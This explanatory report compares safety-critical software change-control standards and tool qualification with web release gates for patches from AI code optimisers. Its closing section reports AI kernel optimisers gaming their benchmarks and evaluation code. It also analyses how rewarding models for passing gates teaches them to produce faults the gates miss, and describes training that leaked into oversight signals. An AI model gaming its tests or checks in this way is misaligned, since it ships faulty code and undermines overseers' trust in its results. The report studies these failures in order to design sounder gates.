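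| ISO 26262-8 | Road vehicles | 2018 | Clause 8 (change management), clause 7 (configuration management) |
| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | 2006, amended 2015 | Clause 6 (maintenance), clause 8 (configuration management, including change control) |

Configuration management means controlling which versions of the code, tests, documents and tools belong to each release.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that aircraft software meets its rules. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA tells companies to carry out a change impact analysis when they modify previously approved software. This written assessment covers how far the change extends, what it affects and what the company must verify again.

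The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, publishes an IEC 61508-3 checklist for assessors. Each modification request has to state the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect. The impact analysis then determines which development phase the engineers must return to. They might return only to the design of one module if they are coding the same calculation in a new way, but they would return to the requirements if they are changing what the software should do.

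ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Under Clause 8 of ISO's *Road vehicles*, a change is planned and formally requested, then analysed and evaluated, and finally implemented and documented. The chip-design company Synopsys says in *Change Management with Impact Analysis During Safety-Critical IP and SoC Development* that the analysis must confirm that a modified part still meets its safety requirements where it will operate. The organisation can then accept, reject or delay the change, according to SemiWiki, a site about the chip industry.

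Clause 6 of IEC 62304 requires a medical device manufacturer to analyse and approve each request to change released software. Clause 8 requires the manufacturer to repeat any earlier work that the change invalidates. IntuitionLabs points out that calling a change "maintenance" does not justify verifying it less, and the same must be true of calling it "optimisation".

Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508-3 closed on November 13, 2026. IEC (2026) says the new edition adds requirements for regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests to find anything a change has broken. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

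Sources disagree about when the second edition of IEC 62304 will be published. Critical Software, an engineering company, says it reached its final-draft phase in May 2026 and should appear by mid-2027. But a project listing for the standard lists a committee draft, a much earlier stage, for May 2026, and IntuitionLabs describes a working draft from July. Publication by mid-2027 therefore looks optimistic.

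### The steps they share

All four standards first require a recorded change request, so that every later document can refer to it. They then require an impact analysis that looks beyond the changed lines. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) recommends that the analysis cover the tools, the processor, configuration data, interfaces and any unmodified code that the change affects. For ECO's C++ patch, which replaced a copy with a reference, engineers would have to check whether any code adds entries to the table while the reference is in use.

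An authorised person then approves the change. IEC 61508-3 requires this approval before the modification begins, and the plan names the people who will make, approve and validate the modification. In ECO, the code's owner sees a patch only after the model has written it and the automated checks have passed. An optimiser that tries 100 candidates could probably still follow the standard's order if a person first authorised work on a particular function and the pipeline treated every candidate as a draft.

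Implementing a change is often the smallest step. Engineers then verify the changed modules, any modules those affect and, where necessary, the complete system. The 61508 Association's checklist allows fewer module tests where a formal proof demonstrably covers the same cases, but engineers still have to test performance. Datadog's proofs for Unicron's message-decoding libraries could justify fewer module tests, but only for the properties they prove.

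Finally, the organisation updates the affected documents and releases an identified version. Under IEC 61508-3, it has to check that the new software has completely replaced the old on the target system, which Knight Capital failed to do. It also keeps master copies of the software and its documents as long as the release is in use.

IEC 61508-3 also requires engineers to verify that configuration data is complete and consistent and has correct values, and to protect adjustable settings against values outside the permitted range. Such checks would have directly defended against the outages at CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare.

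### How effort rises with the possible harm

| Standard | Levels, from lowest to highest | When the highest level applies |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | E, D, C, B, A | A failure could be catastrophic, usually meaning the loss of the aircraft |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | The safety function has to provide the greatest reduction in risk |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL A, B, C, D | A failure could cause life-threatening injuries in a common situation that the driver can't easily control |
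| IEC 62304 | Class A, B, C | A failure could lead to death or serious injury |

Level A is the most demanding level for aircraft, while Class A is the least demanding for medical devices. The draft second edition of IEC 62304 would merge classes B and C into one level, as NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) explains.

In aviation, a higher software level mainly means more independent checking. DO-178C sets 26 objectives at Level D, 62 at Level C, 69 at Level B and 71 at Level A. Someone other than the developer has to verify 2, 5, 18 and 30 of these, respectively. Moving from Level C to Level A therefore adds only nine objectives but 25 independent checks.

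Higher levels also require tests that exercise the code more thoroughly. Suppose a program gives a warning if an aircraft is low and its wheels are up. One test, with both conditions true, runs every statement. Adding a second test, in which the warning stays off, covers both outcomes of the decision. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires evidence that each condition can change the result by itself. For this program, that takes three tests: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, far fewer than its 1,024 possible combinations.

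DO-178C requires tests to cover every statement at Level C and every decision outcome at Level B, and to achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at Level A. The 61508 Association's checklist has a similar progression, with statement coverage from SIL 2, branch coverage from SIL 3 and MC/DC at SIL 4.

Test coverage can be misleading when an optimisation patch removes a visible branch. The faulty ECO shortcut that stores 0 for a new key replaced separate branches for new and existing keys with a single line. A test with an existing key would have covered only one of the original branches, but it covers the whole new line, even by the MC/DC measure. DO-178C requires tests based on written requirements, and these should catch the fault because one requirement would specify what to store for a new key.

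### When a tool needs its own evidence

A company can use a language model to write flight software without qualifying the model, provided it fully verifies the model's output. Qualifying a tool means gathering evidence that it is trustworthy. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software, a company must qualify a tool when it uses the tool to meet a DO-178C objective without verifying the tool's output.

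DO-330, a companion document published with DO-178C, explains how to qualify a tool. According to AdaCore, a maker of programming tools, the committee behind it wanted to encourage automation, as long as the tools were at least as dependable as the manual work they replaced. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-5, the least strict, to TQL-1. According to FAA guidance, the required level depends on the aircraft software's level and on what could go wrong if the tool failed.

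| Use of a tool whose output the company doesn't fully verify | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes part of the flight software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software and also justifies skipping other work, so it could miss an error that the skipped work would have found | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only checks the software, so it could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

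A language model that rewrites a Level A function needs no qualification if engineers review and test the new code as they would a colleague's. If the company skips the code review because it trusts the model, the model must be qualified to TQL-1, which requires evidence that it was developed almost as rigorously as Level A software. Nobody can trace a language model's billions of weights to written requirements, so current models seem unable to meet TQL-1.

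Even after a tool is qualified, the qualification might not last long, because the FAA says a change to the tool or its operating environment calls for another impact analysis. If a provider updated its model every month, that would mean 12 analyses a year.

At Google, human owners review every patch after ECO's model has reviewed its own work, so DO-330 would not require the model to be qualified. If an aircraft manufacturer let such a model replace a required human review, the model would need to be qualified at TQL-5. It would need TQL-4 if its approval also justified skipping tests on software at the two highest levels. The roughly 3,400 patches that Google's reviewers rejected after the self-review are no evidence that the old model ECO used was as dependable as a person.

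The same model might also write a patch and then review it in a separate session. DO-178C defines independence as verification by someone other than the developer, or by a tool that does equivalent work. As with ECO's self-review, the second session could repeat the first one's mistake. That would defeat the purpose of independent verification, even if a company could argue that the review met the definition.

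It takes less work to qualify a simple checker and leave the model unqualified. Unicron's comparison of output hashes, for example, is a short, deterministic program, so it should be fairly easy to qualify at TQL-5. It could support tests against written requirements but not replace them, because it would pass a patch that reproduced a fault in the original code.

Clause 11 of ISO 26262-8 has a similar rule. A company considers whether a faulty tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely the company is to prevent or detect that error. If the company is highly confident that it would, the tool needs no qualification, however complicated the tool is.

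Configuration management may be harder to satisfy than tool qualification. The 61508 Association's checklist requires version control for every tool that creates or tests the software. The operator of an industrial plant can record the exact name of a model it uses over the internet but can't keep a copy, and the provider may retire the model years before the plant closes. A model with downloadable weights would avoid this problem.

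### What recent documents say about AI as a development tool

The published standards contain few rules written for AI that develops software. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report available in full as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), notes that mature safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it. The report suggests classifying each use of AI by its role and by how well existing methods can establish its safety. It puts AI that engineers use only during development in a separate category from AI that runs inside the finished system.

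Deep-learning models mostly fall into the report's two harder classes, and the report says no adequate methods were known for the hardest. But a C++ patch from a language model is ordinary software, which engineers can review with existing methods. The model's own class matters only if engineers rely on the model instead of checking the patch.

A follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn this discussion into requirements. Part 1 covers the use of AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions", according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. That description fits an AI optimiser, so Part 1 is probably the most relevant document in preparation. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026, according to an ISO/IEC project listing.

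*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes guidance for trained models that become part of an aircraft or air traffic system. This is the best-known aviation project on AI, but it doesn't cover AI that writes ordinary flight code, so DO-178C and DO-330 still apply there. The first issue of the guidance covers only models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to Level C. The two bodies were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on December 31.

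The new edition of IEC 61508-3 will tighten the rules for tools in general. The draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), includes a binding annex on confidence in offline tools, which engineers use during development. The annex covers planning a tool's use, classifying the tool and documenting it. An AI optimiser would presumably have to meet these rules, just as a compiler would. By contrast, IntuitionLabs reports that the AI annex in the medical draft adds no mandatory requirements.

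For now, the safest reading of these documents is that a company may use an AI optimiser if it verifies every patch as thoroughly as it would verify one written by a person.

### The same loop in a web service and a flight computer

Suppose a program divides each sensor reading by the sensor's range, so that a full-scale reading becomes 1. The original loop runs `out[i] = raw[i] / range(mode)`. An optimiser proposes calculating `k = 1.0 / range(mode)` before the loop and running `out[i] = raw[i] * k` inside it. Multiplication is usually faster than division, and the new code looks up the range only once.

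The two versions are not quite equivalent. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 49 ÷ 49 is exactly 1, but 49 × (1 ÷ 49) gives 0.9999999999999999. The patch also divides before the loop starts, so if no sensor is connected and the range is zero, it divides by zero, whereas the original never does because its loop doesn't run.

Neither difference matters in a web service that charts factory temperatures. Nobody can see an error in the sixteenth decimal place. On most servers, dividing a fractional number by zero returns a special value for infinity instead of crashing, and the patched code never uses that value because there are no readings to multiply. An exact comparison of outputs would reject the patch, so the operator would set a tolerance, perhaps one part in a million. The patch could then go through its tests, a trial on copied traffic and a full-day canary, and reach all users within two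 days without a person reading it.

Suppose the same loop is in Level A flight software that warns when a reading reaches 1. With the patch, a sensor with a range of 49 could reach full scale without triggering the warning. If the flight computer treats division by zero as an error, an unconnected sensor could also stop the program.

A request to optimise flight software might be rejected, because flight software often runs each task in a fixed time slot long enough for its slowest case, and finishing early then saves nothing. The patch is worth considering only if the team needs a shorter slot, perhaps to make room for a new function.

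If the team goes ahead, the impact analysis should identify that the warning depends on the result and that the processor's handling of division by zero is a risk. The engineers could move the division inside a check for an empty list and make the warning tolerate rounding, or reject the patch. If they continue, they update the written requirements and have someone else review the code. They then test the code with an empty list and with a reading exactly at full scale, and measure the slowest case on the real hardware. At Level A, they also have to verify any compiler-added instructions that they can't trace directly to the source code.

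The change then needs regulatory approval. Under the European rules in EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, a change to an aircraft's design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on properties such as weight, strength or reliability. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 Examples of Major Changes per discipline*, a change to Level A or B executable code should count as major if a failure could have serious effects, whatever the purpose of the change. This applies even to a patch that makes a loop faster without changing its outputs. The main exception is for some changes that only adjust a parameter.

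This process would be far too expensive for most web services. If each patch took 200 hours, the roughly 6,400 ECO patches in production would have needed 1.28 million hours, about 700 years of work for one engineer. Combining patches into larger releases, as aviation does, would reduce the total, but the work would still cost much more than most four-line patches save.

### How the release gates compare

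Canary releases and automatic rollback are hard to reconcile with these standards. A canary release exposes some users to a patch that may still be faulty, which is acceptable for a chart but not for an aircraft's warning system. Automatic rollback works only if a program can be replaced while people are using it, but the FAA calls for protection against accidentally enabling software loading in flight. Safety-critical systems need another response to a fault, such as switching to a backup or shutting down safely.

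The most useful practice for web companies to borrow is a short impact analysis. An optimiser could list every function that uses the changed code, every data format the code writes and every workaround that depends on it. Another tool could check the list of functions against the code. A person would then need to review only the patches with long or surprising lists, which would take much less time than full review.

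| Release gate | Nearest requirement in the standards | What the standards add | What the gate adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow traffic | Repeated tests of changed and affected modules (IEC 61508-3, clause 7.8) | Expected results from written requirements, and a measure of how much code the tests cover | Real inputs that nobody thought to test |
| Canary release | No close match | Complete verification before anyone relies on the change | A limit on how many users a missed fault can reach |
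| Output monitoring | Self-monitoring and fault handling (IEC 61508-3, clause 7.2), review of user feedback (IEC 62304, clause 6.2) | A planned safe response to each fault | Continuous comparison with a trusted version |
| Rollback | Ability to rebuild earlier versions (IEC 61508-3, clause 6.2.3) | Authorisation and checks before reinstalling an old version | Automatic reversal within minutes |
| Provenance record | Configuration management (all four standards) | A link from each change to its reason, its impact analysis and its approval | Tamper-evident signatures, the model's instructions and its failed attempts |
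| No close match | Change impact analysis (DO-178C, section 12.1, and equivalents) | A written account of what the change could affect | Nothing comparable |
| Human review, where a company requires it | Independent verification (DO-178C, most extensive at Level A) | Independent checks of requirements, design and tests as well as code | Nothing comparable |
| No close match | Tool qualification (DO-330) | Evidence about any tool whose output nobody fully checks | Nothing comparable |

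## Can evidence from live traffic replace evidence gathered before release?

Live traffic can replace much of the evidence gathered before release if failures are minor, visible and reversible. Web operators rely on all three conditions when they treat a canary release as the decisive test of a patch. The first few bad answers do little harm, a monitor detects them and a rollback stops them. Safety standards require a company to complete its safety case before anyone depends on a change, because a failure in an aircraft or a ventilator may be severe, hidden and permanent.

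Live traffic must reveal a fault, and the operator must be able to undo the harm, but either condition can fail alone. The bug that made Claude drop its most probable token was easy to reverse, but Anthropic's canary groups didn't reveal it. A patch that shows one customer another's data may trigger an alarm within minutes, but nobody can undo the leak. An operator therefore has to judge each function separately. An online shop can rely on a canary for changes to its product recommendations and still need more evidence before it changes the code that charges customers' cards.

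### A billion hours without a failure

A common target for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend this target as reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The target still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

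Showing that software meets the target is difficult. The 3/n rule applies here with hours in place of copied requests, so showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years on one device.

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a first failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

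Consumer products can accumulate operating hours on a scale once assumed to be too expensive. A million devices running around the clock gather 3 billion hours in 125 days. But these hours are evidence of reliability only if the software and its use stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knows how to use its record in one environment to predict its reliability in another. For example, a million cars driven in mild climates provide little evidence about code that runs only when a sensor freezes.

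Each patch also restarts the count. If an optimiser releases one patch a day to the million devices, each version runs for 24 million hours in total before the next replaces it. A day without failures then shows only that the failure rate is probably below one in 8 million hours, which is 125 times weaker than the aviation target.

Testing on live devices puts their users at risk. If the true rate is one failure in a million hours, a million devices will produce the first failure after about an hour, on average. This is an excellent test for software that draws charts, because it exposes a rare fault and the only harm is one bad chart, but the first failure in flight software could crash the aircraft. Running the new version in the background, without acting on its output, would remove this risk. However, a flight computer's commands affect what its sensors read next, so a background run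 doesn't test how the new version responds to the results of its own commands.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by another route. They start with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the probability of surviving another t hours at

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand, and the same is true of a billion. Strong prior beliefs can raise these odds, but the odds then depend mostly on those beliefs. An observer who expects a million hours before failure at the end of a 1,000-hour test must essentially have expected that at the start.

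Statistical models of debugging, which predict a program's future reliability from its falling failure rate during repair, don't supply the missing evidence. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 removals. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because the easy bugs appear first and the rest become steadily harder to find.

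Evidence gathered before release has the same weakness. The aviation committee that drafted DO-178B, the predecessor of today's standard, set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could confirm one with enough confidence, according to a passage quoted by Littlewood and Strigini. The standard instead prescribes good development practice, which they say provides far less assurance than is needed. The reason to verify flight software before release is therefore that verification can find faults before they hurt anyone, even though it can't prove a failure rate of one in a billion.

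A better solution is to design the whole system so that it can be safe with less reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. About 30,000 representative demands without a failure are enough to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, and a company can run that many before release.

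### Does a small change inherit the old evidence?

A company might object that a four-line patch doesn't turn a program with a billion failure-free hours into an unknown one. Engineers in other fields do build trust by making one small improvement at a time and leaving each in service long enough to establish a record. They can also test a new part under heavier loads than it will carry in use.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that small steps are good practice, but they doubt that much evidence about software carries over from one version to the next. There is no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, and software has no general equivalent of testing under a heavier load. A bad fix can do any amount of harm, however short it is. In some large systems with long histories of repair, another fix was eventually as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

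For example, Littlewood and Strigini note that Bell's telephone switches in America reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990. AT&T traced it to a software update from the previous month that was partly meant to make the switches process certain messages faster.

Optimisation patches have a better claim to old evidence than most changes, because they are supposed to leave outputs alone. A wrong answer from the patched version is either one that the baseline would also have given or one on which the two versions differ. Therefore

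patched version's error rate ≤ baseline's error rate + rate at which the two versions differ.

Suppose years of use have shown that the baseline gives fewer than one wrong answer in a billion. If the patch handles ten million copied requests without a mismatch, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 300 in a billion. The baseline's record still applies to the patched version, but the bound on the patched version's error rate is about 300 times weaker. A formal proof that the two versions always return the same outputs would reduce the mismatch rate to zero. Even then, the baseline's record would apply only to the patch's outputs, and the company would still have to measure its speed and memory use.

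The optimiser's own record is another possible source of evidence. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini calculate the probability that it succeeds next time as (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), again assuming no prior opinion. After 1,000 patches without a known fault, the next patch has about a one-in-1,000 chance of being faulty. At 20 patches a day, that is one faulty patch roughly every 50 days, which many websites could tolerate. The formula also assumes that the next patch resembles the earlier ones and that somebody would have noticed any faults in those.

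Safety standards accept some evidence from past service, called "proven in use", but on strict terms. IEC 61508, the industrial standard, allows the argument only for a specific configuration of a component with a restricted, clearly specified function. The company has to show that the earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones or close enough. The automotive standard, ISO 26262, also requires an assessment of any change made to the component since the observation period. For its highest safety level, it requires a rate below one incident per billion hours, shown with 70% confidence, which takes about 1.2 billion hours of operation without an incident.

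This is easier than the 3-billion-hour test because of the 70% level, but it still suits a stable component in a large fleet far better than code that an optimiser rewrites every day. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 also recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at its highest level. But another part of the standard acknowledges that such tests can rarely demonstrate extremely high reliability.

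### Approving changes in advance

Some regulators now offer an option between requiring full approval for each change and requiring no approval. The company describes its future changes and the tests they must pass, and the regulator approves both before the company develops the changes.

The most developed version comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Significant changes to a medical device normally require a new submission. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a 2022 law lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the FDA's recommendations for AI-enabled devices, and the current edition is dated August 2025.

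A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes, which should be few, specific and testable. It also states whether software will make them automatically, and if so, the FDA suggests setting limits on what the software may change. The second part is a protocol that covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. The company sets its pass marks in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If a change fails and the company can't fix the problem, it records the result and doesn't release the change. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect each other, and their combined effect.

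The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow a plan is. In one, a hospital monitor warns staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor still detects nearly as many real emergencies. If the retrained model also turns out to predict emergencies before they begin, the company can't advertise this ability without a new submission. In another example, a change listed in the plan still falls outside it because the company has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised.

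One real example is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under Fibresolve's plan. The new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original device. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that no subgroup of patients fared unacceptably worse than with the previous version.

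Few companies use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues found them in only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The public documents for 72% of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for, including how users would learn of changes. Dabek and colleagues couldn't identify why other companies didn't use the plans. One possible reason is that companies find it hard to describe a future change precisely enough to test it when they don't yet know what will work.

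The FDA may come to rely more on evidence from medical devices already in use. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, it asked whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* adds that the testing options include running a device without letting its output affect care, which is the medical equivalent of shadow traffic. The discussion paper imposes no requirements.

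The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The Act exempts changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of these changes must be, so a provider can't be sure how broad a class of changes it may exempt in this way.

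The exemption is also written for systems that continue to learn after release, so it doesn't clearly cover patches to the code that runs a fixed model. Many such patches wouldn't need it, because an unplanned change counts as substantial only if it affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A correct optimisation patch should do neither, but the provider would still need evidence that the patch is correct.

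UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates for road vehicles, relies more on the manufacturer's process. An approval authority certifies the manufacturer's system for managing updates for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer records its purpose, the vehicles it suits and the systems it could affect. If the update would change anything the vehicle's approval depends on, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. Otherwise it can release the update under its certified process. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

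Under this regulation, a patch that speeds up a car's music player would need only the manufacturer's own assessment and records. A patch to the braking software might need the authority's involvement if it could affect results from the approval tests. The certificate shows that the manufacturer has a sound process for telling these cases apart, but it does not show that the manufacturer has classified any particular patch correctly.

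### Could a regulator approve an optimiser's patches as a class?

A regulator could approve a narrow class of optimisation patches in this way. The approval would have to describe the kind of change allowed, because "any patch that makes the program faster" describes only the goal and is far too broad. The table adapts the FDA's requirements to a workable class.

| Part of an FDA plan | Equivalent for optimisation patches |
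|---|---|
| Specific list of changes | Named kinds of edit in named functions, with no change to stored data, outgoing calls or permissions |
| Boundaries for automatic changes | A sandbox, and fixed limits on memory and on the slowest permitted run |
| Pass marks set in advance | Exact output match on a stated number of fresh inputs for every kind of chip, or a fixed tolerance for kernels |
| Comparison with original and latest versions | The same two comparisons, for both outputs and speed |
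| No release after an unresolved failure | A permanent record of the failure and a block on resubmitting the patch |
| Assessment of combined effects | A limit on the number of patches before engineers verify the whole program again |

Datadog's Unicron, with its single sandboxed function and exact output check, nearly fits the class. It would fit fully if Datadog stated how many held-back messages each version must process and limited accumulated changes.

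Even an edit as specific as replacing a copy with a reference, as in ECO's C++ patches, can be safe or unsafe depending on the surrounding code. The class therefore can't be defined by the kind of edit alone. It would also have to exclude the unsafe cases, for instance by requiring a proof that nothing changes the table while the reference is in use. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule would fall outside any class based on output equivalence, because its purpose was to change where jobs run.

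The approval should apply to the checks, not to the AI model that writes the patches. If none of the checks rely on that model, the company can switch to a newer model without asking the regulator again. If one of the checks is the model's review of its own patch, switching models changes the evidence, so the approval should lapse. It should also lapse when the program's use changes, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

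The limit on the number of patches depends on how much risk is acceptable for the function. If each patch that passes has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault in 100 patches is about 10%. Keeping the chance below 1% would require the team to verify the whole program again after every ten patches. A canary and a rollback make the 10% risk acceptable for a dashboard, but even 1% is probably too high for a ventilator, so the class should include only patches with a proof of equivalence and a measured worst-case running time.

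## What changes if the optimiser has learned to pass its tests?

Most calculations about release gates rest on three assumptions. The first is that faults are accidental, so nothing in the process favours a faulty patch over a correct one. The second is that testing doesn't affect faults, so code that goes wrong in service would also go wrong on copied traffic. The third is that faults are independent of how the gate is built, so they are no more common in the cases it skips than in those it checks.

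These assumptions are reasonable for a patch that an engineer writes once, but much less reasonable for one chosen by an optimiser that tries thousands of candidates and keeps whichever scores best, especially if training has rewarded the model for passing tests.

### The fastest candidate may just be lucky

Suppose an optimiser writes a set of candidates, none of them faster than the baseline, and each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 1%. The best of 10 candidates will appear to be about 1.5% faster, the best of 100 about 2.5%, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2%, so a longer search produces a larger false gain.

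Real gains shrink in the same way. If the candidates' true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the winner will measure about 3.6% faster. The real share of that gain is

0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

so the true gain is only about 0.7%. The operator should therefore time the winner again on fresh data and ignore the timings that selected it. A hundred new timings would cut the error from 1% to 0.1%. Datadog's DODO also keeps the fastest version it has measured, but Ahmed and Bejda avoided the illusion by confirming the savings after deployment.

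Choosing the fastest candidate that passes the tests can also favour faulty patches. Suppose 990 of 1,000 candidates are correct, and their true speed gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2%, so the fastest gains about 6.5%. The other ten skip a necessary step, run about 10% faster and still pass the tests. The search will nearly always choose one of those ten, so almost every released patch will be faulty even though only 1% of candidates are, and neither the model nor anyone else intended it.

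The 3/n rule for copied traffic also becomes weaker, because it applies to one patch tested once. A candidate with a fault rate of 3/n has a 5% chance of a clean run, so about 50 out of 1,000 such candidates would pass. If the optimiser submits k candidates and releases the first to pass, keeping the overall chance of a mistake at 5% requires a looser limit:

p ≈ ln(20k)/n

For 1,000 candidates, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 10/n, where n is the number of clean requests. Ten million clean requests would therefore limit it to about 10 in 10 million instead of 3. This increase is modest, but the limit holds only if the optimiser learns nothing from the gate except whether each candidate passed.

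### Why gate results make a dangerous reward

An operator may want the optimiser to learn from its failures on copied traffic or in canary releases. But if the optimiser is rewarded for passing these tests, a patch with a fault they can't detect is rewarded as much as a correct one. If the faulty patch is faster because it skips some work, it receives a higher reward.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 patches, of which 100 are faulty, and the gate catches 95 of those. It passes 905 patches, five of them faulty. If the operator then trains the model on these results, the new model might still write 100 faulty patches per 1,000, but with faults that the gate can detect only half the time. The gate would then pass 950 patches, 50 of them faulty. The pass rate would rise from 90.5% to 95%, while ten times as many faulty patches would reach users.

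Adding a second gate may not help much. Two gates that each miss 5% of faults would together miss 0.25% if their misses were independent. But an optimiser rewarded for passing both would learn to produce the faults that both miss, and their combined miss rate could approach 5%.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar problem in statistics, where analysts who repeatedly check their ideas against the same held-back data can easily end up fitting that data. The paper's "reusable holdout" limits how much each check reveals by comparing the answer from the analyst's own data with the answer from the held-back data. If the two are close, it returns the analyst's own answer, which reveals very little about the held-back data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-back answer with random noise added.

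Dwork and colleagues also show that limiting the amount of information in the answers can give a guarantee. The same idea explains why a release gate should return only "pass" or "fail". If the search stops at the first pass, every earlier answer must have been "fail", so the optimiser learns little. If the gate instead returns a score with 1,000 possible values, 100 attempts could produce 1,000^100 different histories. In the worst case, the limit on the fault rate rises to

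(3 + 100 × ln 1,000)/n ≈ 694/n

which is over 200 times weaker than 3/n. A real optimiser would probably not exploit the scores so efficiently, but the operator has no easy way to know how close it comes.

The reusable holdout doesn't allow unlimited testing. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad ideas the holdout can handle grows only with the square of the amount of held-back data. The method also assumes that future data will resemble the held-back data. It is most useful when data is scarce, such as for a rare kind of input that takes months to collect. For common requests, collecting a fresh set is simpler.

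Keeping gate results out of training also takes deliberate effort. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to the oversight signal in about 8% of training episodes, in at least the second such incident. The incident involved a general-purpose model, but a company could leak canary results into an optimiser's training data just as easily.

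Google says in its safety report, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it uses signals from its monitors to harden its systems but avoids using them to train the model, so that the model's written reasoning stays useful for monitoring. An operator could do the same with release gates. When a gate catches a fault, an engineer can add a test for that kind of fault to the optimiser's ordinary tests and then collect new held-back traffic.

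### What optimisers have done so far

Kernel optimisers have often scored well by exploiting their benchmarks. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced large speedups from its optimiser, the AI CUDA Engineer, then acknowledged that the optimiser had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to write kernels, reports frequent exploitation by smaller models in early experiments. When a model can't solve a task, a shortcut may be the only answer that earns a reward, so training reinforces it. The team switched to a stronger model, but some exploitation continued.

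Models were still exploiting their tests in 2026. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identifies six kinds of exploitation during training. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), automatic checks rejected 589 kernels submitted by AI agents, or 14.5% of all submissions, for exploiting the benchmark. That figure excludes any exploits the checks missed.

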